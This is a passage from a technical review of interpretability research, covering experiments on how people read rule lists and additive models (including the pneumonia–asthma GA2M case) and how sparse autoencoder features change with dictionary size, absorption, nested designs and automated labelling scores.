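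In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured the work for a single input more directly, by counting the operations a program performs to reach the output. In one of their decision trees, an input that passes five branches needs 17 operations, and one that passes ten branches needs 32.

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of 930 people, who each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so it is close to the additive models in the next section. Participants calculated each model's output and then judged what it would be after a small change to the input. With trees, 64% of participants got both answers right, compared with 46% with logistic regressions and 36% with neural networks. Guessing would give about 25%.

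People took longer when a model needed more operations, and a few spent over half an hour on a neural network. Decision trees were the only models on which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The neural networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't show whether people did worse on the neural networks because of the number of operations or the kind of calculation.

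In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared these layouts. A decision table is a grid that gives an output for each combination of conditions. According to Lage and colleagues, participants in a credit-scoring task preferred tables to the other layouts and answered more accurately with them. This fits the advantage of sets over lists, since a reader can use one entry in a table without working through the others. Huysmans and colleagues also found that people were generally slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) that this relationship was weaker in parts of the experiment.

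### Naming a recurring concept

The clearest surprise in the alien experiments was that participants were 8 to 15 seconds slower when a recurring combination had a name and a definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. In one of the 2018 sets, for example, the first line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule refers to "windy". Both research teams had expected such names to make people faster. Narayanan and colleagues compare a named concept to a named node in a neural network, so the result seems to count against explanations made of many small, labelled pieces.

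But each named concept in the 2019 experiment appeared at most twice in the rules, so the names did little to shorten the text. Spelling out a two-term concept twice takes four terms, while naming it takes five: two for the definition, one for the name being defined, and one for each use. The name starts to save space at the fourth use, with seven terms instead of eight, and by the tenth use it takes 13 instead of 20. The experiment therefore tested names in a case where minimizing description length would also favor leaving them out.

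The names were also arbitrary. Nothing about coughing suggests that it is windy, so participants could not rely on the word's meaning and had to look up its definition. They also could not learn the definition for later use, because every question concerned a new alien. This resembles building an SAE's dictionary and then using it on one token. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the test with more familiar concepts that are used more often. They also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made them faster.

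The result is still relevant to neural networks, because someone looking at a new SAE for the first time is in much the same position as these participants. The labels may be unfamiliar, and each may be used only once for a given output. But these experiments don't show how much time a label would save an analyst who has used it for months.

### Who the readers were

Over half of the people recruited in 2019 failed to qualify, mostly because they made mistakes on the practice questions. In the conference version of the study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues say this is likely because they designed the tasks for expert users. The people who remained could already handle logical rules without much training, but they had no expertise in the subject, a fictional alien medicine. If experts think in larger chunks, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest,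 doctors reading rules about real symptoms could spend quite a different amount of time on each term.

The sets were also small, with at most ten lines, all visible on one screen. Participants could find the relevant line by scanning for coloured words. The extra second per line is weak evidence about a model with thousands of rules, which nobody could search by eye.

Participants could answer every question from the rules alone and never had to decide whether the rules were sensible. A developer looking for misaligned behaviour has the harder task of noticing that a part is wrong or that something is missing. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs to connect performance on their tasks to finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model.

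### When people prefer longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues question whether people want shorter rules. They give two decision lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms in a standard dataset. The first has 11 rules and 13 conditions, and most of its rules test a single property, such as a foul smell. The second has seven rules and 35 conditions. Its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Both lists pick out all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms without including an edible one. The first list uses more rules than the second, but they are simpler, and the list is shorter overall because it has fewer conditions.

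Fürnkranz and colleagues nonetheless find the longer rules more convincing. They distinguish between rules that separate a class from other classes and rules that describe it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant among other animals, but it leaves out the size, grey skin, tusks and ears. Someone who wants to know what elephants are like would learn more from a longer description.

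To test this, the researchers showed 258 people pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each of the 158 pairs had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. The researchers collected 1,002 judgments and measured the relationship between length and preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean that people favoured longer rules. It was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any domain.

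Part of the preference may come from misreading the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only people who are both, and a reader may likewise think that an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a quiz that people could pass only if they read "and" as requiring both conditions. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but only fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

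The researchers also connect the preference to a well-known reasoning error, judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The comparison is flawed because adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, but adding a condition to a rule can make its conclusion more reliable. Participants may reasonably guess that the longer rule is more often right, since this experiment didn't show them how accurate the rules were.

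When a further experiment did show each rule's accuracy, people favoured the more accurate rule, but the number of cases behind it had no measurable effect on their choices. In one pair, a rule that English-language films are bad was right for 52% of 995 films. A longer rule, limited to English-language films from 2010, was right for 53% of 55 films. With so few films, a difference of one percentage point means almost nothing, so a reader who trusts the longer rule because of it becomes more confident without understanding more.

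Experience with the subject also affects how much detail people want. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against from every attribute. Allahyari and Lavesson studied 100 students, who rated larger models as easier to understand when the data were about employment, which the researchers expected them to know something about. The students preferred smaller models for data about fitting contact lenses, which they were less likely to know about.

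## Experiments with readers of additive models

Unlike the rules in a list, the functions that an additive model adds up have no order:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here E[y] is the expected output, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve that turns the value of one input into a score. When the output is a probability, g usually converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of patients die, the baseline is about −2.2. A patient whose scores add up to +1 then has log odds of −1.2, or a 23% risk of death. The same +1 would raise another patient's risk from 50% to 73%. A given score therefore shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount, but the change in probability depends on the patient's risk without it.

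In a logistic regression, each input's contribution to the log-odds is a straight line. Generalized additive models (GAMs) allow curves, and neural additive models learn each curve with a small neural network. Each network has only one input, so a plot shows everything it does and readers don't have to look inside it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used a version called GA2M, which also has functions fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) of two inputs, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. The training program first fits the best model it can without pairs of inputs, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the top few. Explainable Boosting Machines, a widely used implementation from Microsoft, build the curves and heat maps from many small decision trees.

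Describing a function of 46 inputs with a term for every combination of inputs would take 2⁴⁶ terms, or about 70 trillion. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), analysts commonly keep only the effects of single inputs and selected pairs, and interactions usually weaken quickly as they involve more inputs.

### When a curve can't be read alone

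Correlated inputs are one problem. Suppose a dataset records people's education twice, as a qualification and as a number of years. A model can put the whole effect of education on one curve or split it between the two. It can also double the effect on one curve and use the other to cancel the excess. All these models make the same predictions for everyone in the dataset, but their curves look different. Caruana and colleagues warn that, for this reason, adding or removing an input and retraining would change some of the other curves.

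*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that a function without interactions splits into single-input effects in only one way. That doesn't solve the education problem, because the models are different functions that give the same predictions on the available data but would give different predictions for someone with a doctorate and eight years of schooling.

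*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an additive model includes terms for pairs of features, the same function can have contradictory descriptions. Take an invented risk score that is 4 for smokers over 65 and 0 for everyone else. Here are three ways to write it.

| | Baseline | Smoking | Over 65 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
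| Pair only | 0 | no effect | no effect | +4 if both |
| Large single effects | 0 | +4 if yes | +4 if yes | −4 if either or both |
| Purified | 1 | +1 if yes, −1 if no | +1 if yes, −1 if no | +1 if both or neither, −1 if exactly one |

Someone who reads only the smoking column would conclude that smoking adds nothing, 4 points or 2 points, depending on the description. Lengerich and colleagues choose one description with a procedure they call purification. It subtracts the average of each row of the pair's table and adds it to the matching single-input effect, then does the same with the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions, and it leaves in the pair's table only what no sum of single-input effects could express.

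Those averages depend on who is in the data. The purified version above assumes that the four groups are equally common. If only 10% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers were over 65, smoking would add 0.4 points on average instead of 2. When inputs depend on one another, analysts also have to choose how to average. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) distinguishes a marginal decomposition, which ignores the dependence, from a conditional one, which accounts for it.

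The differences can be large in practice. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and guides bail decisions. Many single-input effects from one popular tree-based method had the opposite sign to those in the other models. A purified model with pairs agreed with the others much better. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. GA2M needs less purification because it fits the single curves first, but some of its curves still changed considerably. Separating the parts can also make each one more complex. Purified curves can be more jagged, since the pair tables may have hidden some of the detail.

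Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) proposed three measures that apply to any model with named inputs: how many inputs it uses, how complex its single-input curves are, and how strong its interactions are. They measure a curve's complexity by the number of straight segments needed to approximate it. Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the predictions that a sum of single-input curves cannot reproduce. It is one third for the smoking example with equal groups, and 100% for the parity of four inputs. Tests with readers are still needed to determine whether three jagged curves are easier to understand than ten straight lines.

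### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

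Another method in the project learned rules, one of which gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The data recorded what happened after this care, but the predictions were meant to help decide who should get it. A model that had learned the pattern might have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home.

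The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because they could fix the asthma problem by changing one weight.

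Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model had 46 single-input terms and ten pairwise terms. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not recognised as problems. An expert can delete or redraw such terms. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one doesn't shift the average score.

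The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve didn't distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, normal rates had all been recorded as 0.

Caruana and colleagues compared the accuracy of several methods on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

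| AUC | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read, but neither was clearly more accurate than GA2M. The comparison leaves out the original neural networks, which had improved on logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. GA2M achieved most of that improvement.

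The case shows that reading single terms can expose a dangerous fault, though it wasn't a controlled test. Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem, and a reader without medical knowledge might have accepted the term. Removing asthma as an input and retraining might not have fixed the fault, because the curve for wheezing could have taken over some of asthma's effect. A reader also can't tell from the curve alone which purposes the term is right for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

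The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues didn't try to go through all of it. They sorted the terms by how much each raised a particular patient's risk. For one high-risk patient, the top six were doses of drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. These terms add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7, not the tripling reported in the paper. Fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but someone looking for another term like asthma would have to check all 4,456.

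### Two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the number of parts while keeping them equally simple. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. For some participants the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight facts. Only some participants saw the model's weights. The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

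In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. More parts can burden a reader who needs all of them at once.

Being able to guess the model's output more accurately didn't lead people to make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights. Most people would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

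The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model predicted a price of $1.516 million because it added the same amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights lowered this inflated price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median, but not in a third, where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model.

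Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the strange layout. In a fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. The researchers attribute the smaller corrections to information overload. That is plausible for a model with eight weights, but less plausible for the two-input model, which was the only one used in this experiment. Seeing the calculation may instead have made the price look justified.

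The model also had no term for the combination of bathrooms and bedrooms, so participants couldn't find the error in any one part. The researchers had used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would price wrongly. But they were looking for ways the model could fail, while the participants were trying to price one apartment.

### How much a curve costs to read

Straight lines are easy to read, but they can misrepresent the data. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) looked for models between a sparse linear model, which keeps only the most important inputs, and a full GAM. Their method straightens some curves, smooths others and removes the least useful inputs. It measures a reader's mental load by counting the sections between the peaks and troughs of each curve.

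To calibrate this measure, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied and tried to memorise sets of charts. A typical bent curve had between three and four sections and added about 15% to the reading time, if the paper's logarithms are natural ones. A straight line in its own graph added about 7%, and a dot on a shared chart of linear weights added about 5%. Per section, a bent curve therefore took less time than a straight line. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several sections together, which would mean that one complex part can take less time to read than the equivalent number of simple ones.

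In the main experiment, 398 people each studied one of three models of Boston house prices. COGAM took about as long to read as the sparse linear model, and people remembered it about as well. The full GAM took longer to read and was harder to recall. With the charts back in view, participants also estimated how the price would change if one input moved from one value to another. Their errors were smallest with the full GAM, larger with COGAM, and largest with the sparse linear model.

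This is good evidence that one explanation can be easier to remember and another easier to use. It doesn't prove that bent curves are better parts, because people could read an answer off a curve, but with the linear chart they had to multiply by a weight. The paper is also inconsistent about which model participants found easiest to understand. Only about a fifth of those who started the survey passed its chart-reading test, so the results probably overstate how well most people would do.

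A later study, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), used 57 participants to examine how visual properties such as the number of peaks and troughs relate to perceived load. Perceived load may not reliably reflect actual effort, since participants in the COGAM experiment rated all three models as similarly demanding even though the full GAM took them longer to read.

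### Experts who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who build models for a living read these charts more critically. Their participants were 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The researchers planted several common problems in census data on people's incomes. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at that age.

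Only four participants questioned the jump. Three noticed that the data included education twice, and one noticed that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" were the same category. Participants did better on a broader question, with ten doubting that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. On average, they spotted fewer than half of the six problems but were fairly confident that they understood the charts. One participant saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense".

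Six of the 11 used a GAM. The others used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, to explain a model made of many decision trees. Kaur and colleagues then compared the two tools in a survey of 197 data scientists. Those who used the GAM read the charts more accurately and reported less mental effort. Separability may have helped, because a GAM has one curve for each input, while SHAP can give the same age different scores for different people. But the underlying models and the design of the charts also differed.

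The researchers rearranged the input names for about half the survey participants so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they weren't significantly less willing to deploy it. Participants with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings for deployment. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on the plots for single inputs, so most could follow the shape of a curve without knowing what its height meant.

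### Separate parts or fewer parts

Whether separability helped readers more than a small number of parts depended on the task. People who predict a linear model's output need every weight, and they did much worse with eight weights than with two, even though the weights were equally separate. Separability mattered more for finding a faulty term. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, too many to add up mentally, but a doctor who looked at the asthma term alone could see that something was wrong. Developers who look for misaligned behaviour have a task more like the doctor's, so separability probably helps them more than a small number of parts would. Separability helps much less when the fault is a missing combination, as it was with the three-bathroom apartment, or when nobody questions what they see. A direct test would have to vary separability and the number of parts independently, which none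 of these experiments did.

These models also started from tables whose columns already had a meaning. Even for the chest X-rays in the pneumonia data, someone had already turned each image into named findings that a doctor understands, such as fluid around the lungs. An additive model of the raw images would have one curve per pixel, and a doctor could read every curve without learning anything about the patient. The asthma problem was easy to see because the records had a column for asthma, whereas the activations of a language model have no such labels.

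## What happens to features when the dictionary grows

A language model's activations aren't labeled the way the columns of a table are, so an SAE has to learn the features, and the researcher has to choose how many. Several research groups have trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations, which shows how the features change as their number grows.

### One city, eleven features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model Anthropic released that year. The same team had earlier extracted features from a one-layer network, and many people doubted the method would work on a large model. The new dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

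The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The two larger dictionaries also had features that didn't come from splitting. Both had a group of features about earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing like it among the nearest features in the smallest dictionary.

The dictionary with 34 million features still had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because several features can specify it together. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for the city would have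 to think of that combination.

The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) to find out which ones get their own feature. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

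| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Even chance of a feature, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item in a collection appears about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. If a dictionary covers the most common concepts first, doubling its size only extends it to concepts half as common as the rarest it already covers.

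The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of its "dead" features may just be rare, since a feature active once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never appearing in a sample of 10 million. The SAEs and Claude 3 Sonnet learned from similar text, so it is unclear whether the rule requires a concept to be common in the model's training data or only in the SAE's. If only the SAE's data matter, researchers could find rare concepts with less compute by training SAEs on texts that are full of them.

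### Broad targets and narrow ones

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. They trained each SAE on the same amount of text and scored it on eight measures. As the dictionaries grew, two scores generally rose for every design. The original model predicted the next token better when it had to work from the SAE's reconstruction, and a language model could describe individual features more accurately.

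Other scores fell as the dictionary grew. One test starts with a classifier meant to recognise people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues switch off the features most closely tied to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. This works well if a few features hold all the information about gender. With 20 features switched off, most designs did worse with larger dictionaries. Twenty is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline persisted when they switched off other numbers of features. They suspect that larger dictionaries spread a concept like gender over more features.

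Larger dictionaries did better in another experiment. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four language models facts about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget one author at a time by suppressing the features that responded most specifically to that author. They measured the ratio of the model's decline in performance on the target author to its decline on the other authors. A ratio of 1 means that performance fell equally on both.

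| Model | 4K features | 16K features | 64K features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

Hatua and colleagues favour the explanation that larger dictionaries give the target author and the other authors more separate features, provided that the model itself keeps them apart. As the dictionary grew, the overlap between the two sets of features fell from 90% to 47% in GPT-2 Large but rose to almost 100% in GPT-2 Small. These figures cover only the 2,048 most relevant features, which is half of the smallest dictionary but 3% of the largest. Over all live features, the overlap in GPT-2 Large fell only to 80%. The explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that forgetting improved.

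The two experiments are probably compatible. A dictionary of narrower features should help with a narrow target, such as an invented author, but hurt with a broad one, such as gender. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of target on the same set of SAEs.

### How a general feature acquires exceptions

In SAEBench, larger dictionaries also did worse on absorption, a fault that affects concepts where one implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that might be active on 95% of them but not the other 5%, for no apparent reason.

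The fault comes from how SAEs are trained. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction **s** and the word "short" by a direction **t**, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is then **s** + **t**, while the activation for "snake" contains **s** but not **t**.

In an orderly dictionary, one feature represents **s** and another represents **t**, and both are active on "short". Training penalises the SAE for the total strength of its active features, which is 2 here.

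A less orderly dictionary gets a lower penalty. Its feature for "short" has the direction **s** + **t**, so it can rebuild the whole activation alone. The general feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain **s** twice. It can do this by responding to **s** minus **t**, which comes to 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is as good as before, but only one feature is active on "short". Templeton and colleagues use a penalty that multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its direction, so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

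The general feature has become "starts with S, except *short*". Every additional word with its own feature can add another exception, so larger dictionaries tend to have more absorption. Rules in a decision list also have unstated exceptions, but a reader can see the earlier rules that cause them. With an SAE feature, the reader can't tell from the label that other features now cover some of its cases.

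*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a formal version of this argument but notes that the proof covers an idealised family of dictionaries and doesn't establish that the best possible SAE would have absorption. In practice, the survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers measure the rate by training a probe to recognise a word's first letter, then finding words for which the main feature for that letter is inactive and other features compensate. This method treats the probe's direction as the ground truth, although the network may not use that direction as a unit.

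Small dictionaries have a complementary problem called hedging. When a concept has no feature of its own, parts of it mix into the features for concepts that often occur with it.

### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

In SAEBench, absorption clearly increased as the dictionary grew for every design except the Matryoshka SAE, where it increased only slightly. This design is named after Russian nesting dolls because each small dictionary sits inside a larger one. For example, training might require the first 2,000 features to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 10,000, and then all 65,000. The smallest group has no room for a feature for "short", so the "starts with S" feature has to be active on that word. That feature has the same strength at every level, so it stays active when the larger groups add a feature for "short".

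Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction for the same number of active features, but they generally got better at removing the influence of gender as their dictionaries grew, while most other designs got worse. This advantage appeared in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may not represent concepts like professions well enough for the test to work.

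Nesting puts general features before specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific feature belongs to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) records these links by giving features a parent and letting a child be active only when its parent is. During training, the program moves dead features to parents that still leave large errors. Ayonrinde and colleagues made an exception to independent additivity for this kind of tree.

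Cao and colleagues treat two features as parent and child only if they are active together and the parent's direction helps reconstruct the child's concept. They added the second requirement because unrelated features can also be active together. For example, they found that a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat".

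With 24,000 features for GPT-2, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and produced many more parent–child pairs that passed both tests. They had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs at 6,000 features but not at 49,000. They also had more dead features than other designs, and some of their pairs still failed the second test. The tree makes a large dictionary easier to navigate but doesn't reduce the number of features.

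Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how many features are consistently useful. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,000 features, kept the ones that contributed most to predicting the next token, and retrained the rest from scratch. They repeated this for seven rounds, and 197 features were selected in both of the last two. This count alone doesn't show that those features are consistently useful, because the procedure made it easier for features to be selected again. Each round started with the previous round's selection in place, and the researchers chose only from those features and the smallest nested group.

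### No single correct set of parts

If there were one true list of features, a large enough dictionary might find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be broken down further.

The researchers tested completeness by stitching, which means moving features between SAEs of different sizes. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary improves a smaller one's reconstruction, the feature contains information the smaller one lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary probably had that information already and now counts it twice. The researchers could predict the result fairly well from how closely the new feature's direction matched that of the most similar feature in the smaller dictionary.

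In a comparison of two SAE dictionaries for GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

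Other features in the larger dictionary replaced existing ones, and some resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each picture. A larger dictionary can instead have nine combined features, such as "blue square", with only one active for each picture. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 separate features or 100 combined ones. As with the French recipes earlier, training for sparsity favours combined features even when they don't shorten the code.

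To see whether features in a large dictionary were combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE described 49,152 features using 2,304 components, with about four active for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many of the components resembled features that a small SAE had learned directly from GPT-2's activations.

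The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the decomposition leaves out a lot. In another test, a language model used descriptions of the components to choose the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so a broad hint like "science" would often have been enough. A reader also couldn't identify Einstein from "famous German scientist", since that fits Max Planck equally well. The experiment is stronger evidence that large-dictionary features share components than that the smaller components are the real units.

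Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete dictionary of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models, and none of their dictionaries were close to the size of Anthropic's.

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on data in which some features occur only together with others. None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. But on other artificial data, SAEs recovered almost all the true features when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. The dependence between features may explain the difference, and real concepts often depend on one another.

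### What labelling scores measure

Nobody can label 65,000 features by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature, and the description is scored by the accuracy of these predictions. In a variant called fuzzing, the test passages have some words marked, and the model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

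These scores do pick up some real differences. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares neurons in ordinary networks with neurons in a network that allows only a few to be active at once. For each neuron, the labelling model classified twenty passages by whether they activated it, and ten of them did. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse network and 67% for an ordinary network of the same width, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites evidence that the scores agree closely with human judgments of how interpretable a neuron is.

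However, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features can score well even when the network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open research models, and on copies with randomized weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word produced a different random input each time it appeared.

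The control suggests an explanation. Random weights still turn each word into a distinct pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn features for individual words. A feature that responds only to "table" is easy to describe and predict, even in a network that has learned nothing about tables.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how many different words activated each feature, and they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The labelling scores also separated the two kinds of network better in small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in one-layer networks. SAEs also found far more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. A good labelling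 score therefore shows that a description fits the feature, but it is weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

SAEBench scores rise with dictionary size, but a dictionary could score higher just by having more features for single words, since narrower features are easier to describe. The scores also barely reflect absorption. A judge given the description "words that start with S" will see active passages that fit it, and a random selection of inactive passages will seldom include exceptions such as "short", so the feature can still get an excellent score.

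### Diminishing returns

Reconstruction also improves less with each doubling of the dictionary. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs with 32 active features on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The best SAE with 16,000 features explained 65.3% of the variance in the activations. Doubling the dictionary three times, to 128,000 features, added 2.8, 2.2 and then 1.7 percentage points. Each doubling also needed about twice as many different activations to train on.

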